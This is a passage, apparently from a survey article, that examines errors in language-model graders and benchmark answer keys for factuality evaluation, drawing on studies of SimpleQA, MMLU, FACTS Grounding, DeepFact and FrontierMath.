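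Some of the wrong references were plausible and others were random. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon. The plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random one was Joyce John II, who is not a football player. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, first with the original reference and then with the wrong one.

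| Grader | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Scores dropped most on answers that graders should have accepted because they matched the wrong reference. A grader that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test. Llama 3.3 70B scored well below that, so it must also have accepted at least a quarter of the original answers, even though they contradicted the reference.

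Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong graders have this weakness and that larger models are not reliably better. But in their results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and letting Qwen3 30B reason before answering removed most of that model's losses. The problem is probably much smaller for current graders than for GPT-4o, though many published scores come from graders of GPT-4o's generation.

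Instructions helped only partly. When the wrong references were random, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. When the wrong references were plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Real mistakes in an answer key are usually plausible ones, such as a date off by a year, so the results for plausible replacements are more relevant.

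Lee and colleagues found that the losses from ignoring the reference were largest for stable, well-known facts and smallest for facts that change quickly. This is surprising, because one might expect graders to ignore the reference mostly on obscure or recent facts, which they know poorly. Lee and colleagues also used a grader's own answer as the reference on questions where that answer disagreed with the original reference. The grader did about equally well with either one, which suggests that it usually accepted a correction when it did not know the answer. Graders may therefore follow the reference more reliably on SimpleQA, whose questions are mostly obscure.

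The risk is greater when a fact seems settled but the grader's information is out of date, for example when someone has just broken a long-standing record. The grader may then reject a correct answer even though the reference supports it. Disputed facts carry a similar risk. If the benchmark's makers follow one convention for the length of a river and the grader learned another, the grader may mark answers by its own convention, which appears nowhere in the benchmark.

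A grader is right to override a reference answer that is false. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and a grader that detected those faults could give credit for true answers. But the score would then depend on which facts the grader gets right, so changing the grader would in effect change the answer key. The grader could also pass a false answer because it makes the same error as the tested model. It would be safer for the grader to apply the reference as written and separately flag any reference that looks wrong, so that a person can check it and correct the key for every model.

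### Adding facts to the reference

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (August 2026), Feng, Zhang and Chen of the University of California San Diego tested FactForm, a method that lets the grader go beyond the reference only under set conditions. A language model first searches Wikipedia and writes a short factual note. It sees only the question, so it cannot look for evidence that favors the answer being graded. The grader then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed choices. A program converts the choices into a score between 0 and 1.

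An answer that matches a reference normally gets full credit. If it doesn't match, the note usually determines the score, and the grader's own knowledge counts only when the note doesn't settle the matter. In that case, an answer the grader considers correct gets 0.75 and one it is unsure about gets 0.5. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches the reference. The grader's overall estimate that the answer is correct also contributes slightly to the final score.

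Feng and colleagues tested the method on 998 answers from EVOUNA, the dataset introduced in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. People looked up the facts for 400 of them. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were correct. FactForm's balanced error, which averages its error on correct answers and its error on incorrect ones, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. Giving the note to conventional language-model graders lowered their error by 0.017 to 0.019, so about half of the improvement came from the facts and the rest from the form.

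The improvement came from answers that the references had wrongly excluded. On answers that EVOUNA labels correct, a plain comparison with the reference was more accurate, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with 0.244 for FactForm. FactForm also gave more credit to false answers than the strictest conventional grader did, and cost about four times as much. Its advantage in balanced error disappeared when the researchers replaced the grader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GPT-6.1 Terra. FactForm is therefore most promising for old or incomplete answer keys, and its extra notes may make grading worse on a carefully checked benchmark.

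### Rewording the grading prompt

A small change in the wording of the prompt can also change a grader's verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 graders and 880 items, 250 of which concern factuality. Two versions of the factuality prompt are "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Both require a yes or a no.

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also sent each prompt twice unchanged. They subtracted the rate of agreement between the two repetitions from the rate of agreement between the two wordings. For factuality, the difference averaged −0.057 across the 24 graders that were consistent enough for the comparison, which means that rewording the prompt changed about six more verdicts in a hundred than repeating it did. The effect ranged from about one in a hundred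 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 14 in a hundred for Mistral's Magistral Small.

Rewording a grader's prompt can change individual verdicts without changing a model's score. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict every time it received the same factuality prompt, but changed 4.4% of its verdicts when the wording changed. The share of statements it marked correct would move by 4.4 points if all those changes went in one direction, but would stay the same if half went each way. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so its main result does not show which wording is better.

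Repeating identical prompts was an important control. When the researchers ran Haiku through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, its grades matched on only 91% of repeated factuality prompts. The apparent effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0, because the grader was already so inconsistent that rewording made little further difference. Without the control, an evaluator might wrongly conclude from this drop that the grader had become more reliable.

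Graders were much less stable when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, with an average difference of −0.181. Merging the five ratings into two categories shrank the difference to −0.074, so more than half of the instability came from the finer scale. This supports using labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" where the question allows them.

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and its factuality prompts contain no reference answer, so the graders had to rely on their own knowledge. Wording may matter less when the grader has an answer to compare with. In the TriviaQA experiment, which supplied reference answers, the best graders agreed with people about equally well under four prompts of very different lengths. The researchers also withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious flaws, including a prompt that reversed the meaning of yes and no. They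 rebuilt the benchmark and published every prompt, but nobody has independently confirmed that the prompts in each new pair call for the same judgment. Unlike rewording a prompt, changing the grading rules, as SimpleQA Verified did, is supposed to change the verdicts.

### Showing the grader other answers

Some evaluations show the grader more than a question and an answer. For example, if several AI agents have discussed the question, the grader may see their discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (August 2026), Guerra, Qu and Hu tested how this affects the rating of an answer.

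Four small open-weight models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each model then saw six invented responses from other people, which were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed, and answered again. Graders rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six responses and once with them. The same four models graded answers on all three benchmarks, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also graded those on TruthfulQA.

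The extra responses shifted the graders' ratings in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave the same answers higher ratings when the visible responses were correct and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and both OpenAI models did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. Two evaluators could therefore report different effects of group discussion only because they chose different graders. The researchers did not record whether the rated answer agreed with the other responses, so the experiment does not show whether Mistral was following the majority.

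The graders in the main experiment had no reference answer, which left more room for other influences on their ratings. In a separate check, Guerra and colleagues had the four small graders rate answers already known to be correct or wrong. The graders gave correct answers a 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases without a reference and in 97.5% with one. The reference also widened the gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.59 points to 3.30. A reference might therefore also reduce the effect of other people's responses, but the researchers did not test a reference and those responses together.

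### Answers with a known number of errors

Another way to test a grader is to put errors into correct answers and see whether the score falls as it should. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with long answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions. A language model wrote five versions of each answer, ranging from an accurate paraphrase to a text in which most of the important facts were wrong. To check the method, two people compared the model's versions of 20 answers with a human expert's versions, without knowing which was which, and usually had no clear preference.

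Six open-weight models then graded the answers directly, each with a single prompt. The researchers compared them with methods that split an answer into claims and check each one against the reference. They measured how well each method ordered the five versions, on a scale where −1 means every added set of errors lowered the score. The direct graders ranged from −0.70 to −0.86 and the claim-based methods from −0.94 to −0.96.

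Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods used different models. However, Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups. It reached −0.86 as a direct grader and −0.94 when it split the answers into claims for a smaller specialized model to check, which is better evidence that the method itself matters.

Still, the test favors methods that count errors, because the researchers defined an answer's quality by how many facts they had changed. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first three corrupted versions contain wrong dates and other mistakes but still say the colonies had been under British rule. Only the last says they had been under Spanish rule. A grader that checks only the answer to the question should accept all but the last version, yet this experiment would count that as a failure. The results are useful for judging the overall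 accuracy of a long answer, but they do not show that SimpleQA should use claim-based grading. The paper dates from September 2026, but its experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and the graders are mostly small or old.

### When grading errors favor one confidence measure

Developers also use factuality grades to choose a measure of a model's confidence. The measure should be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, so that the model can abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Grading errors can make the worse of two measures look better, even when both are tested on the same answers.

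*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, a 2025 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) paper by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, explains how a grader's mistakes can bias comparisons between confidence measures. A common test of a confidence measure is how often it assigns more confidence to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one. Random grading mistakes move the result toward 50%, the level of chance, without systematically favoring any measure, but mistakes that are related to the confidence measure bias the comparison.

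The main example is answer length. One simple confidence measure multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token in its answer. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer about 0.35, so longer answers look less certain. Older graders that count overlapping words also tend to give longer answers lower scores, even when the answers are correct. Part of the measure's apparent ability to predict mistakes therefore comes from the grader's bias against long answers.

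Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence measures under seven kinds of grader, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor of correctness under word-overlap graders, but it came last when a language model did the grading. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model grader agreed with the human markers almost as well as they agreed with each other. Language models are therefore the better graders here, but they can have other biases. For example, the researchers suggest that a model's choice of words might affect both the confidence it states and the grade it receives.

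Feng and colleagues derived an exact formula for a related comparison, which uses Brier scores. Let p and r be the confidence that two measures assign to an answer, y its true correctness and g its grade. A grading error changes the difference between the two Brier scores on that answer by:

−2(p − r)(g − y)

Suppose an answer is correct, and one measure gives it a confidence of 0.72 while the other gives it 1.00. If the grader marks the answer correct, the second measure is better by about 0.08. If the grader wrongly marks it incorrect, the first measure appears better by about 0.48, a shift of 0.56. The error would not have affected the comparison if both measures had given the same confidence.

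The effect was large in their pilot study. The researchers used exact-match grades to select new methods of calculating confidence, which appeared to be 0.239 points better than the models' own stated confidence. With human labels for the same 141 answers, the new methods were 0.103 points worse. At a threshold of 80% confidence, a system using them would have accepted about 57 fewer correct answers per hundred and avoided only about 8 more wrong ones. In a second test with new questions, the new methods were only 0.017 points worse, a difference that could have been due to chance.

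### When a grader favors its own company's models

Benchmark makers often use a grader from a company whose models they are testing, as OpenAI does with SimpleQA. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models preferred their own answers or those of closely related models. For its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured a self-preference of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

That is a small average effect, but it cannot be converted directly into points of factuality score. A grader might add a tenth of a point to every answer, which would rarely change a verdict of correct or incorrect, or it might add a full point to one answer in ten. A reference answer also leaves less room for preferences about style. The greater concern for factuality may be that a grader and a model from the same company have learned the same falsehoods, so the grader misses the model's errors.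 None of the experiments described here measures how often that happens when the grader has a reference answer.

Guerra and colleagues checked whether their result arose because some graders came from the same model family as the models they rated. When they removed those ratings, each grader still reacted to other people's responses in the same direction. This rules out shared family as the explanation, but it does not show that the graders were impartial.

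### What a panel of graders can fix

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether long answers are faithful to a given document, uses several graders to reduce such biases. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the graders first disqualify responses that do not do what the user asked, then judge whether the document supports the remaining responses. The score combines the graders' verdicts. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists the original graders as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

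A panel like this dilutes self-preference but does not remove it. Suppose each grader adds 3 points to the scores of its own company's models and scores all others without bias. After averaging, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each gain 1 point, while a model from Meta or DeepSeek would gain nothing. The panel would still be fairer than a single grader, which would give one company's models the full 3 points.

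How much a panel helps with other errors depends on whether its members make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Most of the tests asked how one short text relates to another, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. For each item, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

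effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of graders at that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6.

All nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as the best single grader's 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best grader requires comparing all of them with correct labels. The nine graders averaged about 67.5% accuracy on the main test, calculated from their published error rates, so the panel was a good choice for someone who did not know which grader was best.

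*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, reports a more favorable result. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual grader. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and different-family graders. The most similar pair in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using graders from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors.

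Neither study tested grading against an answer key, and people disagreed on many of Kohli's items. The correlations might be lower for a simple task such as comparing two dates. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, Kohli's nine graders were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

A panel reduces errors peculiar to one grader, including random changes of verdict, unusual strictness, a misreading by one model and part of any self-preference. It can also hide strong reactions in opposite directions, such as those Guerra and colleagues found, so each grader's results are worth publishing alongside the average.

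A panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members make, such as rejecting a correct answer that the key omits. Feng and colleagues found 26 correct answers that are labeled incorrect in EVOUNA, and graders given only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Averaging more such graders would not have helped, but giving them retrieved facts raised the averages to between 0.65 and 0.78. Panel members can also share a factual error or a poor grading prompt. In about half of the errors that all nine graders made in Kohli's main test, the graders reported a contradiction where people saw none.

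### Human samples and fixed versions

The most direct way to find errors that graders share is to have people mark a sample of the answers. A sample limited to answers on which the graders disagree would miss errors like the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong in Kohli's test. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three conventional graders, and a random 233 of the other 831. They then gave the random answers more weight so that the sample represented the full set. This design concentrates the work on difficult cases without assuming that agreement means accuracy.

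Human markers who only compare an answer with the reference can find the grader's mistakes but not errors in the reference. To find both, they have to look up the facts. They also make mistakes themselves. Feng and colleagues' annotators initially disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers.

The sample that people grade cannot always be small. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, combining it with human labels can at most halve the number of labels needed. This could seriously limit evaluations of the strongest models, for which no better grader exists. The sample also needs answers from each tested model, because a grader's bias can differ between models. Gemma 2B, one of Thakur and colleagues' weaker graders, scored some models higher than people did and others much lower.

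Keeping the grader fixed prevents a change of grader from looking like progress by the tested models, though it does not make the verdicts more accurate. The evaluator has to fix the exact model version, the prompt and the settings. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that the program that sends the prompts must be fixed too. A company can update a model without changing its public name, so Feng and colleagues recorded the system identifier that DeepSeek returned with each response and confirmed that it stayed the same throughout their main test.

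FACTS Grounding shows how easily readers can miss a change of grader. Google DeepMind calls version 2 "an extended benchmark" in *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, its December 2025 announcement of the wider suite. In the technical report, Cheng and colleagues explain that version 2 uses the same test prompts as version 1 but new grader models. They tested candidate graders and prompts on 320 private examples, which is a good reason to trust the new panel but does not make the old and new scores comparable.

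Evaluators should eventually replace a grader, because an old one keeps its weaknesses. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22 points as a grader when the reference answers were plausible but wrong, while GPT-5 lost about one. The best way to change graders is to save the tested models' answers and regrade them with both the old grader and the new one. A reproduction study from October 2026 includes a regrading of this kind for TruthfulQA. If a model's score rises by 3 points when only the grader changes, those 3 points are not an improvement in the model. The shift can differ between models, so the evaluator needs to regrade the answers of every model in the comparison.

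## Audits of the answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key are harder to find than a grader's mistakes, because someone has to work out the true answer to each question.

### OpenAI's check of SimpleQA

After two trainers had agreed on every answer in SimpleQA, OpenAI had another trainer answer a random sample of 1,000 questions. This trainer's answers matched the agreed ones 94.4% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the other 56 cases by hand. In half of them, or 2.8% of the sample, the question was sound, but the grader had wrongly rejected the trainer's answer or the trainer had made a mistake, such as misreading a source. In the other half, the question was faulty, for example because it was ambiguous or websites gave conflicting answers. The estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty comes from this half.

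With 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, sampling error alone puts the rate between about 2% and 4%. A bigger problem is that OpenAI inspected only the disagreements. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken web page, they would have agreed on a wrong answer, and OpenAI would not have inspected it. The grader may also have accepted some answers that did not match.

The method also misses many questions that have two defensible answers, because it catches them only when the new trainer prefers the other answer. The first two trainers agreed on the same answer, so it is probably the one most people find first. If one person in three would choose the other answer, an extra trainer would catch only a third of these questions, and 28 detected faults would mean about 84 in the sample. The one-in-three figure is hypothetical, but the 3% estimate is more likely to be too low than too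 high.

### How Google built SimpleQA Verified

Google's corrected edition has 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Haas and colleagues report how many questions were left after each step and how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on them.

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Removing questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
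| Removing questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respecting publishers' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolving conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Adding acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

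Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that had learned a single list of founding dates could gain up to 2.7 points. Another 809 questions were cut because they relied on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies use their pages. Balancing mainly removed questions about dates, which fell from 32.8% of the original set to 22% of the final one, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

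The researchers looked for conflicting sources using the links supplied with SimpleQA and several models with web search. They corrected some answers and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one distinct answer. They also removed 44 numeric questions for which at least one source differed from the reference answer by more than 5%.

These 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that point, whereas OpenAI's estimate implies only about 121 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA. Part of the gap probably comes from Google's broader standard, since a stray figure found by one search model could count as a conflict. The earlier steps had also favored questions that several models got wrong, and a question with a faulty key often looks difficult because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The 12% suggests that OpenAI's check missed many faults, though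 for these reasons it is not an error rate for the original benchmark.

The next step changed how the grader treats numbers. OpenAI's grading prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the grader rejected a reply of 2,111,532. Google's version accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. That range is generous for a question that asks for "the exact number", because a rough guess of 2.2 million now passes. Of the roughly 200 numeric answers the researchers classified, 89 still require an exact match and most of the others allow about 1% either way.

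To find other weaknesses in the grading prompt, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times with a high degree of randomness, then read the replies whose grades varied most. In one case, the question asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, and the model replied that it could not find him and that he might have played at a lower level. The new prompt includes examples of such replies, so that the grader consistently marks them "not attempted", and an instruction to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer.

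Resolving the conflicts and adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The final step removed 73 questions that three other models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6, about what one would expect if Gemini 2.5 Pro had also answered all 73 correctly. The original score was 55.1, so a reader who saw only the first and last scores might think the corrections had made almost no difference.

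### Whether the difficulty filter favors other models

Google's difficulty filter used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that all three models had answered incorrectly. A filter like this puts the models it uses at a disadvantage. Suppose two models can each answer 400 of 1,000 questions, including 200 that both can answer. If a benchmark maker keeps only the 600 questions that the first model fails, the first will score about 0% and the second 33%, although they know the same amount.

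Google's filter was much milder, but the scores do show signs of this effect. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new questions than on the original SimpleQA with the same grader model. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9, and the other nine models moved by less than 2 points each. The filter included a model from Anthropic but none from DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4 was 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on the original questions and 5 points behind it on the new ones.

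The pattern is less clear for Google's own models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5, even though the filter included an older Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both versions. The other steps also changed the mix of questions, so the filter may not explain all of the Claude models' losses. Publishing every model's score after each step, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would show how much the filter contributed.

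Removing only the questions that every model in the filter answers correctly is safer, because each of those models loses the same number of correct answers and their order cannot change. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know the facts about Kiswahili and English that teachers need when teaching children to read. They used ten models to select the questions and dropped 237 English ones, 217 of which all ten models had answered correctly. The ranking was the same before and after the selection, but this was largely guaranteed because removing those 217 questions could not change it. The researchers also repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, about 90% of the chosen questions were selected again, so the selection did not depend much on any one pair.

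Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the proportion of faulty ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and found 107 that all of them missed. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, judged the reference answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%), compared with only 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinicians checked these verdicts, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference is large.

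Very hard questions also take a lot of work to check. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. It attributes the benchmark's faulty answers partly to the incentive the makers used to collect questions.

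### Kinds of fault

Some reference answers are wrong. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. But GDP stays the same, because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports. The case comes from a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

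Other questions are ambiguous. One SimpleQA question is how long P. N. Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India, in years and days. He held the post from July 12, 1985, to December 20, 1986, which is 1 year and 161 days, or 162 if both the first and last day count. The reference answer was 161, and the original grader rejected 162. Haas and colleagues now accept either count.

Sources can also conflict even when the question is clear. One SimpleQA question is about the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, and its reference answer is 105 km. A model answered 103 km, adding that the organizers had shortened the race because of extreme heat. The revised key accepts 103 to 107 km. Accepting a range works for small numerical differences but not for disputes about who did something first.

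A fact can also change after a benchmark's makers write the answer key. OpenAI excluded questions whose answers were likely to change, but even a published law can contain an error that is corrected later. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives an example from the European Union's rules on plastics that touch food. The published text made a certain test optional, and an official correction made it mandatory. All five models said the test was optional. Across 59 such questions, 127 of the models' answers committed to either version, and 57 of those gave the superseded one.

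An outdated key can be hard to notice, because models that learned the old version will give the same outdated answers. Mismatched versions can also lead a checker to reject a claim. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reviewed 606 medical claims that an automated checker had rejected and found that 37 followed a different version of the guidelines from the one the checker had.

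Finally, a key can leave out valid answers. Lelièvre and colleagues' graders may overlook differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing, but must never accept an unlisted synonym, so the list has to include every valid answer. One question asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb, and the listed answer is "ukanusho". During development, the researchers discovered that some lists were incomplete when many models kept giving the same valid synonym. A native Kiswahili speaker who specializes in early literacy later edited ten of the Kiswahili questions, mostly to add valid answers. The final test has 135 questions, so ten such gaps could lower a model's score by up to 7 points.

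The losses can be larger on tests that grade an answer by comparing its text with the reference. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers marked wrong on questions about text in photographs. On one benchmark, ST-VQA, the language model accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official program had rejected, which raised the tested models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The scores could only rise, because answers marked correct were not rechecked.

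### When models agree against the key

An easy way to look for faults such as missing synonyms is to check the questions on which many models give the same unlisted answer. Yue and Vance tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. In 69 cases, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could determine whether the key was right in 63 of these cases. It was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

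But an audit that relied on unanimous opposition from the models would have missed about 60% of the known errors, as EconoTimes notes. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the keys for these questions, and all 12 models had opposed the original key in only 34 of those cases. Such an audit misses an error if even one model picks the faulty answer, whether by guessing or because it has learned the same mistake.

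Agreement among generated answers is also weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight answers per medical question. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on one standard benchmark and 79% on an especially difficult one. These rates depend on the existing answer keys, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected if their answers to each question were unrelated. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the key, but because they may share a mistake, someone still has to look up the answer before changing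 it.

### Letting models challenge the key

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such checks a permanent part of a benchmark. Under its "audit-then-score" procedure, when a model's verdict differs from the key's, the model submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor, either a human expert or another AI system, compares this evidence with the explanation stored in the key and accepts the better-supported verdict. The benchmark's makers then publish a new version of the key and score the model against it.

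The researchers developed the procedure for claims in long research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. Even specialists find such claims hard to check. Experts with PhD-level knowledge judged claims from reports on their own subjects, among which the team had hidden 143 claims with known answers. The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts from increasingly capable AI agents, their accuracy was 90.9%.

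The team had deliberately inserted errors into 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts' first labels were clearly poor, but the hidden claims are a better test of catching planted errors than of judging an ordinary mix of true and false statements.

When the first agent challenged the experts, they accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and it was right. It misled them in 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong. In another 16 cases both were wrong, and the experts corrected none of them.

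An auditor who is sometimes misled gives the challenging model an advantage. Suppose a key has 50 wrong labels among 1,000 true-or-false claims, and two models each judge 90% of the claims correctly, with unrelated errors. Both score 86% against this key. Only the first model submits challenges. It disagrees with the key on 140 claims, correctly on 45 and incorrectly on 95. If the auditor accepts correct and incorrect challenges at the rates above, 36 correct changes and about 16 incorrect ones enter the key.

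The key's errors fall from 50 to about 30, but the first model now scores about 91% and the second about 88%, even though they are equally accurate. Both benefit from the correct changes, but the first also gets credit for its own mistakes that the auditor accepted. Errors that only the second model's answers could have exposed also remain in the key.

Huang and colleagues' own system, DeepFact-Eval, raised challenges in two of the three rounds and then came first on the revised benchmark, with an accuracy of 83.4% against 69.1% for the best competitor. Raising challenges may have contributed to this lead, but it probably does not explain most of it. SmolAgents, which raised the challenges in the other round, scored 68.8%, slightly below a competitor that had raised none. DeepFact-Eval also did at least as well as every competitor on the claims with known answers, which the challenges could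 not alter.

The researchers' results on older benchmarks are weaker evidence. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on one of them, SciFact, rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after they reviewed the cases where its answer differed from the key. As with the photograph questions, a review limited to one system's apparent errors can only raise that system's score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, acknowledges a similar limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, so the key's overall error rate is still unknown.

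Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated revisions could fit the key to the challengers' tendencies. They plan to have experts recheck the key whenever changes affect more than 5% of the labels, and to start new audits only when a challenger outperforms the current key on the claims with known answers. Limiting audits this way saves money, but a weaker model would not trigger one even when it is right and the key is wrong.

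A fairer procedure would accept challenges from every tested model and hide from the auditor which model raised each one. The auditor would also check a random sample of unchallenged claims, since these may contain errors that the models share with the key. This need not take much more work, because the auditor could review fewer disputes and spend the time saved on the random sample. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, reviewing three-quarters of the disputes brought the key to 89.5% accuracy on the known claims, compared with 90.9% for reviewing all of them.

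### What happened when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath

Early estimates of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, as happened with FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

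The final figure was higher still, at 42%. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, dated 12 June 2026, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. The earlier 2% counted only the errors Epoch already knew about, and few people can check problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

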